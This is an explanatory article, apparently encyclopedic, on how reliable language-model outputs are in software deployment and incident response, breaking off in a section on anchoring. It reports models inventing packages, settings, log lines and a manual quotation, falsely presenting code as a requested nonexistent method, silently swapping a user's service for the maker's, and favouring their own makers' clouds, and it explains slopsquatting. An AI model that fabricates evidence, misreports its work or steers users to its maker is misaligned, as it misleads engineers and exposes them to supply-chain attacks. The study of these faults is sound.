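# Reliability of Large Language Model Outputs in Software Release and Operations

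## Language models in releasing and running software

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and produce new text in reply to a prompt. Code, configuration files and server logs are all text, and software companies now use the models to change their services and keep them running. The models write and review code, rate the risk of changes, look for the causes of outages and sometimes repair them. They also make several different kinds of mistakes. How much harm a mistake does depends on where in this work it occurs, so judging the harm requires some knowledge of how software reaches its users and what happens when it breaks.

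### The path of a change

To change a service, an engineer writes a diff, a proposed set of changes to its code or configuration (many tools call it a pull request). A colleague reviews the diff and approves it or asks for corrections. After the diff is merged into the shared code, a build system turns that code into something a server can run, and automated tests check the result. Any of these steps can be a gate, a rule that stops a change from being released until some condition is met. For example, a diff cannot be merged without approval, and a failing test blocks the release.

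A new version can pass its tests and still fail in use, because test environments differ from the live service and no test suite covers everything users will do. Many teams therefore begin with a canary release. A small share of machines or users (the canary) gets the new version for a limited time, while the rest (the control) stays on the old one, and the team compares the two. The worked example in Google's *Canarying Releases* has a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If the team sends it only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, instead of the 20% it would be if the team released it everywhere at once. If the canary's error rate strays too far from the control's, the team rolls back, or restores the previous version. Otherwise, the team increases the new version's share until it has all the traffic (the full release).

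A canary release reveals a fault only if the team measures its effects and the canary runs long enough for them to appear. Google prefers to measure error codes and response times because users feel those directly, whereas processor use can vary without affecting users. A canary that runs at a quiet hour will miss slowness that appears only under heavy load. Some bad changes therefore pass every check, whether a person or a model wrote them. In Google's experience, pushes of new code or configuration trigger most incidents.

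### The path of an incident

An incident is a failure in a running service that people must respond to. It usually starts with an alert, an automatic message that some measurement has crossed a limit. The engineer on call first judges how serious the problem is. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers to mitigate a major outage before looking for its cause. Mitigation is any action that restores the service, whether or not anyone understands the fault yet. Examples include rolling back a release, sending traffic away from a broken group of machines, and switching off a feature to reduce the load.

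The search for the cause relies on telemetry, the records that a running system keeps about itself. *OpsLLM* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these records into three kinds. Metrics are measurements over time, such as processor use or the delay before a reply. Traces follow a single request through all the components that handle it. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Root cause analysis uses these records to find the original fault. In *OpsLLM*, a complete answer names the component where the trouble began, the time it began and the reason. The component with the most visible errors may be the wrong one, since failures spread to other components that depend on the faulty one.

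Engineers diagnose failures by forming hypotheses and trying to disprove them. If an application cannot reach its database, the database may be refusing connections, or the network between them may have failed. Logging in to the database with the application's credentials can rule out a refusal. Some tests affect the system being tested. Google points out that more detailed logging can make a slow system slower.

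Almost every discussion of automated diagnosis returns to the shortcut of asking what changed last, since a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. Google recommends this question as a productive place to start, and it is, because many incidents begin with a push. But engineers who stop there can roll back a release that didn't cause the problem. This could have happened in Google's own case study of an application on App Engine, the company's platform for hosting other people's software. The application's response times had grown nearly tenfold, and its processor time had nearly quadrupled. The shift happened on a Saturday with no release under way. The latest pushes had finished days earlier, and other applications on the same infrastructure were fine.

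### Where a model's output enters

A model's output enters these two paths in one of four forms: an artefact, a score, a diagnosis or an action.

An artefact is something the team can keep and inspect, such as code, a configuration file, a test or a repair script. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, describes a set-up in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro proposes the fix for an incident as a pull request for a person to review. (An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a shell or a query interface and reading the results.) Such an artefact still has to pass review, tests and a canary release, like any other change.

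A score is a number or grade that the model assigns, such as the chance that a diff will cause an incident or the model's certainty about its own answer. A score has an effect only when a person or a gate uses it, for example by requiring a second reviewer for every diff above some threshold. Related products give the same kind of judgment in words. AWS Ops Agent, formerly called DevOps Agent, examines changes before deployment and, according to AWS, checks whether they would break alarms, access permissions or data flows. If the model rates a dangerous change as harmless, nobody notices the error until the change is live.

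In an example from AWS, an alarm about server errors triggers an agent, which tests one hypothesis after another until it finds a database that is limiting writes because of a recent code deployment. The agent posts its analysis to the team's chat, names the change responsible and suggests either adding database capacity or rolling back the change. Amazon's Kiro team runs a similar triage agent. According to Somarouthu in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, it posts a diagnosis and leaves the decision to an engineer.

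When a model takes an action, its output changes the running system. Products differ in how much human control they allow over these actions. AWS Ops Agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS states that nothing runs until the customer approves. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent* describes a rival product that connects to telemetry, incident tools and code repositories, and automates triage, mitigation and resolution. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping running services available. In one Microsoft demonstration, the agent learns a service's normal response times, detects that a new release is slower and swaps the healthy version back in without human approval. Microsoft lets each team choose how autonomous the agent is.

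An action of that last kind skips most of the checks an artefact goes through. No one reviews it first, and there may be no canary. Whether to let a product act alone depends on how often it is right, which its maker's description of its purpose does not show.

### Reliability and capability

A model's output is reliable if it is correct at a known rate under stated conditions. This idea comes from older software engineering. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues start from the American national standard, which defines software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. For a language model, they replace the period with a number of future tasks. If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the probability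 of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that is right 98% of the time therefore has only about a 36% chance of completing fifty tasks in a row without a mistake (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Tasks can be independent only if each one starts in a fresh session. An agent that carries memory from one step to the next violates this assumption, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such agents need a different reliability model.

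The "stated conditions" matter as much as the rate. Engineers describe them with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in use. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 90% of configuration mistakes and 30% of hardware faults. If 90% of a team's incidents are configuration mistakes and the rest are hardware faults, the model is right 84% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). For a team with an even split, the same model is right 60% of the time. A benchmark score is also a weighted average of this kind, based on the mix of tasks the benchmark's makers chose.

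Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say any reliability claim needs a definition of failure, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, and evidence. They count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on unsound reasoning, and they count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its evidence is too thin and hands the case to a person. They also require a team that changes the model, the prompt or a tool to retest whatever the change affects. This is demanding for products that their makers update constantly, but without retesting, the known failure rate is for an earlier version of the system.

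Capability, as distinct from reliability, is the ability to succeed at a task at all. One correct diagnosis of a hard incident demonstrates capability but is very little evidence that the next ten will be correct. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one very reliable within its limits. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference. If one agent always solves seven kinds of incident and never solves three others, and a second solves each of the ten kinds 70% of the time, both average 70% across the ten kinds. A team can give the first agent the seven kinds it solves and handle the other three itself, but it can't know which of the second agent's answers to trust. Telling the two agents apart requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

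Researchers disagree about whether reliability includes the severity of failures. Rabanser and colleagues count safety, which they define as limits on how much harm a failure does, as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat safety as a separate property, because a system can fail often but harmlessly, or rarely but disastrously. The two positions are closer than they look, since Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. For software operations, it seems clearest to keep the two properties separate and to ask how often an output is wrong before asking how much harm a wrong one would do.

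### Four faults in one incident

An invented incident shows the main ways a model's output can be unreliable. At 14:00 an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service. Among other things, the release changes the port, the numbered channel checkout uses to reach the orders database. At 14:10 an alert shows that one payment in five is failing, and the engineer on call asks an agent for the cause. The agent's answer is that the new release uses the wrong port. It cites a log line from 14:04 in which the database refuses a connection, gives its certainty as 95% and recommends a rollback.

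The port is in fact correct. A disk in the database machine is failing, and the metrics show that writes to it began to slow at 13:40, twenty minutes before the release.

The log line does not exist. Output that presents something nonexistent as real, whether a log line, a setting or a software package, is called a hallucination. This is the easiest of the faults to establish, because it takes only one search of the logs. The invented line also makes the answer persuasive, since an engineer in a hurry takes a quotation with a timestamp for evidence.

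The answer names the latest release as the cause even though the slowdown started earlier. If the model names the latest release regardless of the evidence, it has a bias, meaning an error in a consistent direction. A single wrong answer may be chance, so detecting the bias requires many incidents in which the model keeps naming the latest release when the timing rules it out. This bias can look like skill, because if releases cause 60% of this organization's incidents, a model that always names the latest release will be right 60% of the time without reading any telemetry.

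To judge the model's stated certainty of 95%, the shop has to collect all the answers given with that figure and count how many were right. If about 95 in 100 were right, the stated certainty is well calibrated. In this shop 60 in 100 were right, so the model is overconfident by 35 percentage points, and this would be true even if today's diagnosis were correct. The overconfidence matters in practice because an engineer who would want a second look at 60% may well roll back at once at 95%.

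The month before, a release really had contained a wrong port, and the model found it within minutes, as it usually does. When a disk is failing, the model is nearly always wrong. This is brittleness, a sharp loss of accuracy when inputs differ from familiar ones. The shop could detect it only by comparing different kinds of incident, because it could not have predicted the model's accuracy on disks from its record on wrong ports.

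This answer has all four faults. They may have contributed to one another, but fixing one would not fix the rest. Without the invented log line, the answer would still blame the release, and with an honest confidence of 60%, it would still miss the disk. If the port had been wrong, the diagnosis would have been correct, but the log line would still have been invented.

A wrong answer can also be free of all four faults. Suppose another model reads the same telemetry, cites only lines that exist, considers both the disk and the release, and gives a 60% probability that the release is the cause. Over many incidents, it shows no bias towards blaming releases, it does about as well on disk problems as on port problems, and its 60% answers are right six times in ten. This afternoon, the release is not the cause. The shop can still work with a model like this. One engineer starts the rollback,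 which is easy to undo, while another checks the disk.

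## Hallucinated packages, settings and evidence

The log line in the checkout incident was a hallucination in the strict sense, meaning output that presents something nonexistent as real. Many writers use the word more loosely. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes a formal definition under which a model hallucinates whenever its answer differs from the correct one, along with a proof that every model will do so on some task. Under that definition any error is a hallucination, so the proof shows only that no model is always right. The strict sense is more useful to a software team because the team can check whether a package, setting or log line exists.

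### Bugs, outdated facts and guesses

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, separate hallucinations in code from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program while keeping the things it relies on. Sorting code that stops one item too early has a bug, because the algorithm is real and a small change to one condition repairs it. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` contains a hallucination, because no such module exists and the only repair is to use something else. In borderline cases, a model picks a real function that suits the task badly. Dasu and colleagues call this an error as long as the function could meet the requirement under some reading, but a hallucination if the model claims that the function does something it doesn't.

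A model may also give outdated facts, such as a setting that the software maker withdrew after the model was trained. The error message is often the same as for an invented setting, but engineers can distinguish the two by checking the software's release history, because only the outdated setting works with an older version.

If the agent in the checkout incident had blamed a failing disk without reading any metrics, it would have guessed correctly. The guess would have become a hallucination if the agent had supported it with an invented disk measurement.

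### From a name to an installation

When a model invents a package name, it can do more damage than when it invents a book title, because developers install packages by name. A package is a bundle of reusable code. Python developers get most of theirs from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers from one called npm. The command `pip install` or `npm install`, followed by a name, fetches whatever package has that name, and the package can run its own code on the developer's machine.

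If nobody has published a package under the invented name, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. If a stranger has published one, the developer runs the stranger's code, which can spread to every program that depends on the developer's. When an agent installs packages by itself, nobody has a chance to notice an unfamiliar name first.

### How often models invent packages

Later studies build on the measurements in *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The team had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The rest were coding tasks that a language model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages.

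An import statement does not show which package provides the imported code, so Spracklen and colleagues collected package names from the install commands in the models' answers. They also asked each model which packages its code required and which would help with the task. They then checked every name against lists of the packages on PyPI and npm as of January 2024.

Of the 2.23 million times the models named a package, 19.7% referred to one that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. The true rates may be higher, since a name the model invented would have counted as real if someone had already published a package under it.

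Many invented package names recurred when the same prompt was run again. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Only 19% of the distinct invented names came from more than one model.

Outdated knowledge explains almost none of the hallucinated package names. Of 76,489 hallucinated Python names, only 133 belonged to packages that PyPI had once carried, while 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages. Misspelling isn't the main cause either, since nearly half the names differed from the nearest real one by six or more characters. Further training can reduce these errors. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on valid answers only, its hallucination rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of standard coding problems it solved also fell, from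 51.4% to 25.3%.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In the fourth version of the study, from November 2026, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions refer to packages that don't exist. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small open models are still far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of its Python packages, and a Qwen model of similar size invented 49.0% of its Ruby packages.

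Churilov concludes that the newer models match the best commercial models of 2024, citing the 3.59% hallucination rate that Spracklen and colleagues reported for GPT-4 Turbo, but that rate covers only Python. All five newer models had higher rates than GPT-4 Turbo in Python (4.4% to 6.0%) and lower rates in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%, against 4.0%). The comparison is rough because Churilov took package names from import lines as well as install commands, whereas Spracklen and colleagues asked the models for them. Still, every newer model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 pattern. Churilov suspects that Python's less uniform naming habits give a model more ways to build a plausible wrong name.

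### Two rates and the effect of refusals

Churilov reports two rates. The rate per mention is the share of all package mentions that are invented, and the rate per generation is the share of all answers that contain at least one invented package. The table shows both rates and each model's refusals, which include any answer without usable code. The last column is calculated from the other columns and excludes refusals.

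| Model | Per mention | Per generation | Refusals | Per generation, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per package mention but the lowest per generation. A refusal contains no package names, so it doesn't affect the rate per mention, but it counts as a clean answer in the rate per generation. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the prompts, and when refusals are excluded it drops to third place per generation. It still has a lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro because its answers mention fewer packages, so each answer has fewer chances to include an invented name. Churilov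 ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its refusals may not be typical.

A hallucination rate that falls when a model returns no code is a poor guide to which model to use, because a developer who asked for code has not been helped. The rate per mention has the opposite weakness, because a model can lower it by naming many well-known packages alongside the invented one.

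### When correct code counts as an invention

The earlier versions of Churilov's study looked package names up in a registry and got a good many wrong, because the name in the code is sometimes not the name in the registry. For example, a Python developer who wants to read YAML files installs a package called PyYAML and then writes `import yaml`. The code is correct, but a search for a package named after the import may find nothing, and the earlier versions counted such names as hallucinations. Spracklen and colleagues had rejected import lines as evidence for this reason.

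For the fourth version, Churilov removed the import names of known packages and checked the remaining names against the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two separate methods failed to find it, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. Churilov also compared dates, so that a package published after the model's answer still counted as invented. Every model's rate of invented names fell by about a fifth. Of the 1,394 names supposedly invented by Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 were correct import names and 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them.

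The correction also changed the list of names that all five models invent. Earlier versions reported 127 such names, and the fourth version reports 104, of which 88 are for Python. The figure of 127 was a miscount, since the old method gives 139 names when applied to the stored data. Of the 35 names removed from those 139, 26 were correct import names, five belonged to packages that already existed, one came from an error in reading the answers, and three remain undecided.

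Some correct but rare import names are probably still counted as inventions, because Churilov's list covers only about 1,157 common ones. This can only inflate the Python figures, and it may account for part of the gap between the two languages. An import name can also do harm if a model or a developer uses it in an install command, because the command fetches whatever package has that exact name. Churilov therefore kept every name that appeared in at least one install command.

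### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means publishing a malicious package under a name that language models tend to invent, and waiting for someone to install it. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) traces the word to a conversation in April 2025 with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, though researchers had described the attack in 2023. The attacker needs no access to the victim or to the company behind the model. According to Churilov, anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, neither registry reviews first uploads, and collecting invented names on the scale of the study costs about $1,160.

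Repetition makes the attack practical, since a name that comes up only once is of little use to an attacker. The 104 shared names are under 5% of the distinct names that Churilov found, but they account for 42% of the mentions of invented names. One package registered under a shared name could reach users of all five models. Attackers cannot register every name, because four of the 104 are in a part of npm reserved for the makers of Ember, a JavaScript framework, and PyPI prohibits some names.

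Of 2,282 invented names, outsiders registered 25 (about 1%) within roughly six months. At least one of those packages carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep the names from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware.

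Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of those six months, so it was possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names gained an owner, as did 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. However, the test was so small that it could reliably have detected an increase from 1% only if the rate had reached about 10.5%.

Tools that detect invented packages by looking them up in a registry can no longer catch an invented name once someone publishes a package under it. The lookup then succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the package is safe.

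### Invented names in the request

The prompts in these studies were ordinary programming questions. Developers also ask for things that don't exist, perhaps because a colleague or another model mentioned them. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no correct program could satisfy, some for nonexistent software and some for mathematical impossibilities, and gave them to 17 open models. The models hallucinated answers to 54% of the requests and refused 31%. The hallucination rate for nonexistent npm packages was 94%. This rate is not comparable with Churilov's 3.6% to 5.0%, because the prompts already contained the false name and the model didn't have to invent it.

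One request used a made-up Rust compiler option, supposedly to produce a more secure program. All but one of the models accepted the option as real. The answer from OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B described it as still experimental, gave commands for installing the special compiler version it was said to need, and included a table of common problems and fixes.

The largest models hallucinated on 32% of impossible tasks, compared with 84% for the smallest. The gap was narrower for nonexistent software, at 61% for the largest and 88% for the smallest, probably because textbooks explain why certain algorithms cannot exist, but no text lists every package that doesn't exist. The wording of a request also mattered. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language.

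The models were rarely too cautious about solvable tasks, wrongly refusing only one of 1,547. In about a fifth of the hallucinated answers, the model warned that what the task called for might not exist or might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway.

### Settings in Terraform and Kubernetes

Infrastructure code describes servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool such as Terraform creates them from those files. Terraform relies on plug-ins called providers, usually one for each cloud platform. A provider's schema lists every resource type the provider can create and the arguments and nested blocks each type accepts. Checking the schema for a given provider version therefore shows definitively whether a setting exists.

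*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 458 Terraform tasks. Terraform's technical checks rejected 62.9% of the resulting scripts and reported 774 errors. Of these errors, 61% were arguments that the schema did not allow (326), unsupported blocks (104) or nonexistent resource types (44).

Nekrasov and colleagues searched the provider's release history to check whether the settings GPT-4o got wrong were outdated or had never existed. Only 17 of the 326 arguments and two of the 104 blocks matched a recorded withdrawal, and none of the resource types did. They classify the remaining 96% as hallucinations. That share is probably too high, for much the same reason as Churilov's first count. Terraform gives the same message for an argument that does not exist and for a real one in the wrong place, and Nekrasov and colleagues count both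 as hallucinations unless the history records a withdrawal. The sample message they print concerns `set_identifier`, which is a real argument of that resource. The finding that outdated settings were rare seems more reliable than the exact share of hallucinated ones.

When Nekrasov and colleagues added relevant parts of the schema and documentation to the prompt, the share of scripts that passed the technical checks rose from 37.1% to as much as 75.3%.

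Newer models do better without that help, at least on common tasks. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 AWS tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. Terraform's validation command accepted 85.3% of the scripts from GPT-5.4, 80.4% from a Claude Opus model and 78.6% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper does not count invented settings separately, but its description of the failures suggests that other faults have become more important. GPT-5.4 and Claude most often referred to a resource that the script did not define. Under the debugger test this is a bug, because adding the missing definition repairs it. Gemini typically failed by relying on an outdated fact, using syntax that newer versions of the AWS provider no longer accept.

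Many scripts that passed validation failed at the next step, where Terraform works out what it would create. Only 59% to 71% of the scripts from these three models passed both checks. The failures at this second step were usually caused by a variable without a value, which is again an omission rather than an invention.

There is less evidence on invented settings for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines according to files called manifests. *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) reports that a specially trained model passed 91.5% of its tests. The failures were mostly schema errors, such as a real field in the wrong part of the file or a missing required field.

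An invented setting is usually less dangerous than an invented package, which an attacker could publish under the same name. Terraform also rejects an unknown argument before it changes anything. Automatic repair can undo this protection. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) describes a tool that corrects manifests, including those written by language models, by filling in missing fields and deleting sections that the schema does not recognize. If a model had invented a field to restrict access to a service, deleting it would make the file valid but leave the service unrestricted.

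A setting that exists but has the wrong effect passes the technical checks without any repair. In one task from Nekrasov and colleagues, the user asked for a "serverless" message-processing cluster, whose machines AWS manages. GPT-4o wrote the resource type for an ordinary cluster, which is valid but not what the user asked for.

### Invented evidence and false reports

A model invents evidence when it cites a log line, a measurement or a quotation that the supposed source does not contain. Dasu and colleagues asked for code that relied on the false belief that a program on an Intel processor can write 64 bytes to memory in a single step that all the processor's cores see at once. In response, gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from Intel's manual that guaranteed this behaviour, and based its code on it. Like the log line in the checkout incident, the quotation makes a wrong answer look as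 if someone had checked it.

Cossio separates hallucinations that contradict the model's own input from those that conflict with the outside world. An agent that misreports logs it has just read makes the first kind of error. These errors are easier to catch in incident diagnosis because the agent's claims can be checked against the logs, which is why a single search was enough to expose the invented log line.

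A false report of completed work is a statement that the model has done something it has not. In another request from Dasu and colleagues, the user asked for the "Hirsch-Tanaka" method of indexing text of any length in a fixed amount of memory. The method does not exist, and all 17 models hallucinated. gpt-oss 120B presented its code as the method, but it had redefined the memory requirement to exclude the memory holding the data. The equivalent in operations would be an agent that reports a successful rollback after the rollback command has failed.

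In 43% of the hallucinated answers that Dasu and colleagues collected, the code used only real packages and functions and would have run, but a comment, a name or the explanation was false. A registry lookup won't catch these errors. Someone has to compare the claim with what the code does or, after a rollback, with the version that is running.

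## Bias in recommendations, diagnoses and reviews

A model is biased if its errors lean in a consistent direction, for example if it blames the latest release regardless of the evidence. To measure a bias, researchers need many answers to similar questions and a standard for what those answers should have been.

### Why repeating the question does not help

Suppose a change has a 30% chance of causing an incident, and a model's repeated estimates of that chance scatter around 20%. The scatter is random error, and the gap of 10 percentage points is bias. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of nine independent estimates has a standard deviation of 4 points (12/√9), but it is still centered on 20%. In general, the expected squared error of an average of *n* independent answers is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*, where *b* is the bias and *σ* is the standard deviation of a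 single answer, so asking more often reduces only the second term.

Taking a majority vote over several answers can make bias worse. Suppose a failing disk caused an incident, and the model's diagnosis is the latest release 80% of the time and the disk 20%. The majority diagnosis from five independent runs will then be the release about 94% of the time. An engineer who sees the runs agree may well take this as confirmation.

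Unlike a diagnosis, a choice of library or cloud service often has no correct answer, so researchers compare a model's choices with an even split, market shares, other models' choices or a reference solution. Any of these comparisons can reveal a preference. The preference is an error only if it leads to worse choices, and that is much harder to show.

### Preferences for cloud providers and tools

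In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 17,014 prompts for programs that need an outside service, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting. Some prompts asked for new code. The others supplied code that already used a service and asked the model to debug it, extend it, test it, translate it into Java or remove unused parts.

Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unevenly the models chose among providers in the new code. The index is 0 if every provider appears equally often and approaches 1 if one provider accounts for all uses. The median was 0.80. For comparison, ten providers would have an index of 0.81 if one had 91 of every 100 uses and the others had one each. In speech recognition, about 79% of the programs used Google's service.

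The generated programs did not use cloud providers in proportion to their market share. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, yet more than 30% of the programs used Amazon and only 2% used Microsoft Azure. Market share is a rough measure of what programmers use, because it may not match the share of public Python code that uses each cloud. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which is an odd description of either company's cloud.

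The clearest errors in the study are silent substitutions. In 2% of 571,057 answers to prompts that contained code, the model replaced the user's service with another provider's without being asked. One of the researchers had seen this happen when Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, was asked to debug a program that used a speech tool called Dragonfly and rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. Substitutions were most common in debugging and in translation between programming languages, and occurred in only 0.3% of answers that added tests or features. Some of the substitutions in translation may have been unavoidable, since not every Python library has a Java version.

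Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. They used a small set of prompts, many of which had caused substitutions before, so the starting substitution rate was about 30%. The rate fell to about 10% with an instruction to keep the named service, but rose to about 44% with a general request to be fair and objective. For new code, asking for five versions with different services lowered the average Gini index from 0.86 to 0.76, but the user then has five programs to read.

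*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own makers in 20 programming scenarios where several providers offer comparable services. It compared how often each of ten models chose its affiliated provider, meaning its maker or its maker's close partner, with how often three unaffiliated models chose the same provider. Six of the ten showed a statistically significant preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google 18.8 percentage points more often than the unaffiliated models, and Amazon's Nova Pro chose Amazon 12.2 points more often.

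The preference grew to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Nova Pro when the models worked as agents and built ten-file projects. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, it also chose Google 90.3% of the time in four later files whose tasks did not depend on the first. Part of this is sensible, because engineers ordinarily keep a project on one cloud. But four of the five affiliated models that could be compared stuck to their first choice 30 to 47 points more than unaffiliated models that had started with the same provider.

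Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the preference. Choosing the provider beforehand works better. When Catal and colleagues named a provider in the prompt or supplied a first file that used it, the model largely kept to that provider in later files, and did so more closely when the provider was the model's own.

Agents also choose tools while they work. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models sets of five web services that could all answer the same question, and rotated the list so that each service came first equally often. They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even:

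*δ* = ½ Σ |*Pᵢ* − 1/*K*|

Here *K* is the number of services and *Pᵢ* is the share that service *i* received. A model that picks one of five services 57% of the time and divides the rest evenly scores 0.37, the average score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also favoured certain positions in the list, with scores from 0.17 to 0.50. Shuffling the list spreads the effect of position evenly over the services but does not reduce the preference for particular services. Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering the list down to the relevant services and picking one at random. They report that this reduces the bias substantially while still covering most tasks.

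In all this research, a model's preference is easiest to measure among interchangeable services, where it does users little harm and mainly hurts rival sellers. When services differ in price or speed, a fixed preference can lead to a worse recommendation, but an uneven split in recommendations doesn't prove there is one because it may reflect those differences.

### The popular library as a default

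The hardest case is a model that keeps recommending the most popular library. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. The prompt told the models to use some external library, which may have encouraged this, although other wordings gave similar results. The tasks also have many good solutions besides the reference ones.

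There is a good argument for the popular choice, because more people have found its bugs, more people can maintain the code, and the models are better at using it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages and found a significantly higher success rate in mainstream languages than in niche ones. A team that asks for a rare library may get worse code, even if the library is the better tool.

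A library's popularity is an imperfect guide even to the quality of the code that models generate with it. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) covers six models and 170 libraries, and reports significant differences in code quality for 11.17% of library pairs. Two libraries can differ this way despite having similar functions and popularity.

A better test of bias is whether a model's choice changes with the requirements. Twist and colleagues described five projects for which Python is usually considered too slow or too limited in its control over memory, including a trading platform that must respond very quickly. They had each of eight models write the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust, a language built for such work. For the trading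 platform, seven of the eight models used Python most.

When Twist and colleagues asked the same models to rank languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the models used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. This is the best evidence that the habit is a bias, because the models' code did not follow their own recommendations. Someone could still defend Python for a first prototype, which is all the prompts requested. Choosing the popular library seems a sound default when the requirements leave the choice open, but a bias when it goes against a requirement in the prompt.

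Most professional work happens in existing projects, where earlier decisions narrow the choice of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents had written for public projects. The agents imported 3,988 external libraries in total, whereas each model in the earlier study had used between 32 and 39. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new library to a project, so the variety probably reflects the projects more than the agents. This suggests that a model's bias towards certain libraries matters most when a project begins.

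Preferences also change between versions of a model. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add feature flags". The agent's most common choice was to write the code itself rather than use an existing product. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up by Amplifying, which sells such benchmarks to toolmakers, found that the share of home-made solutions had risen from 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Claude Fable 5. For caching (keeping recent results in memory for reuse), the share rose from 0% to 57%. A home-made cache is fine for a small service on one machine, and Fable 5 included a note with every cache it wrote, naming Redis, an established product, as the later replacement. For payment systems, by contrast, Fable 5 chose Stripe all 21 times. A team that has learned one model's habits would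 need to check them again after an upgrade.

### Anchoring in diagnosis

Anchoring means settling on one hypothesis early and neglecting the alternatives. It biases a diagnosis towards whichever explanation came first, rather than always towards the same cause, as a habit of blaming releases does. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring and 15 other reasoning failures in 48,000 simulated diagnoses.

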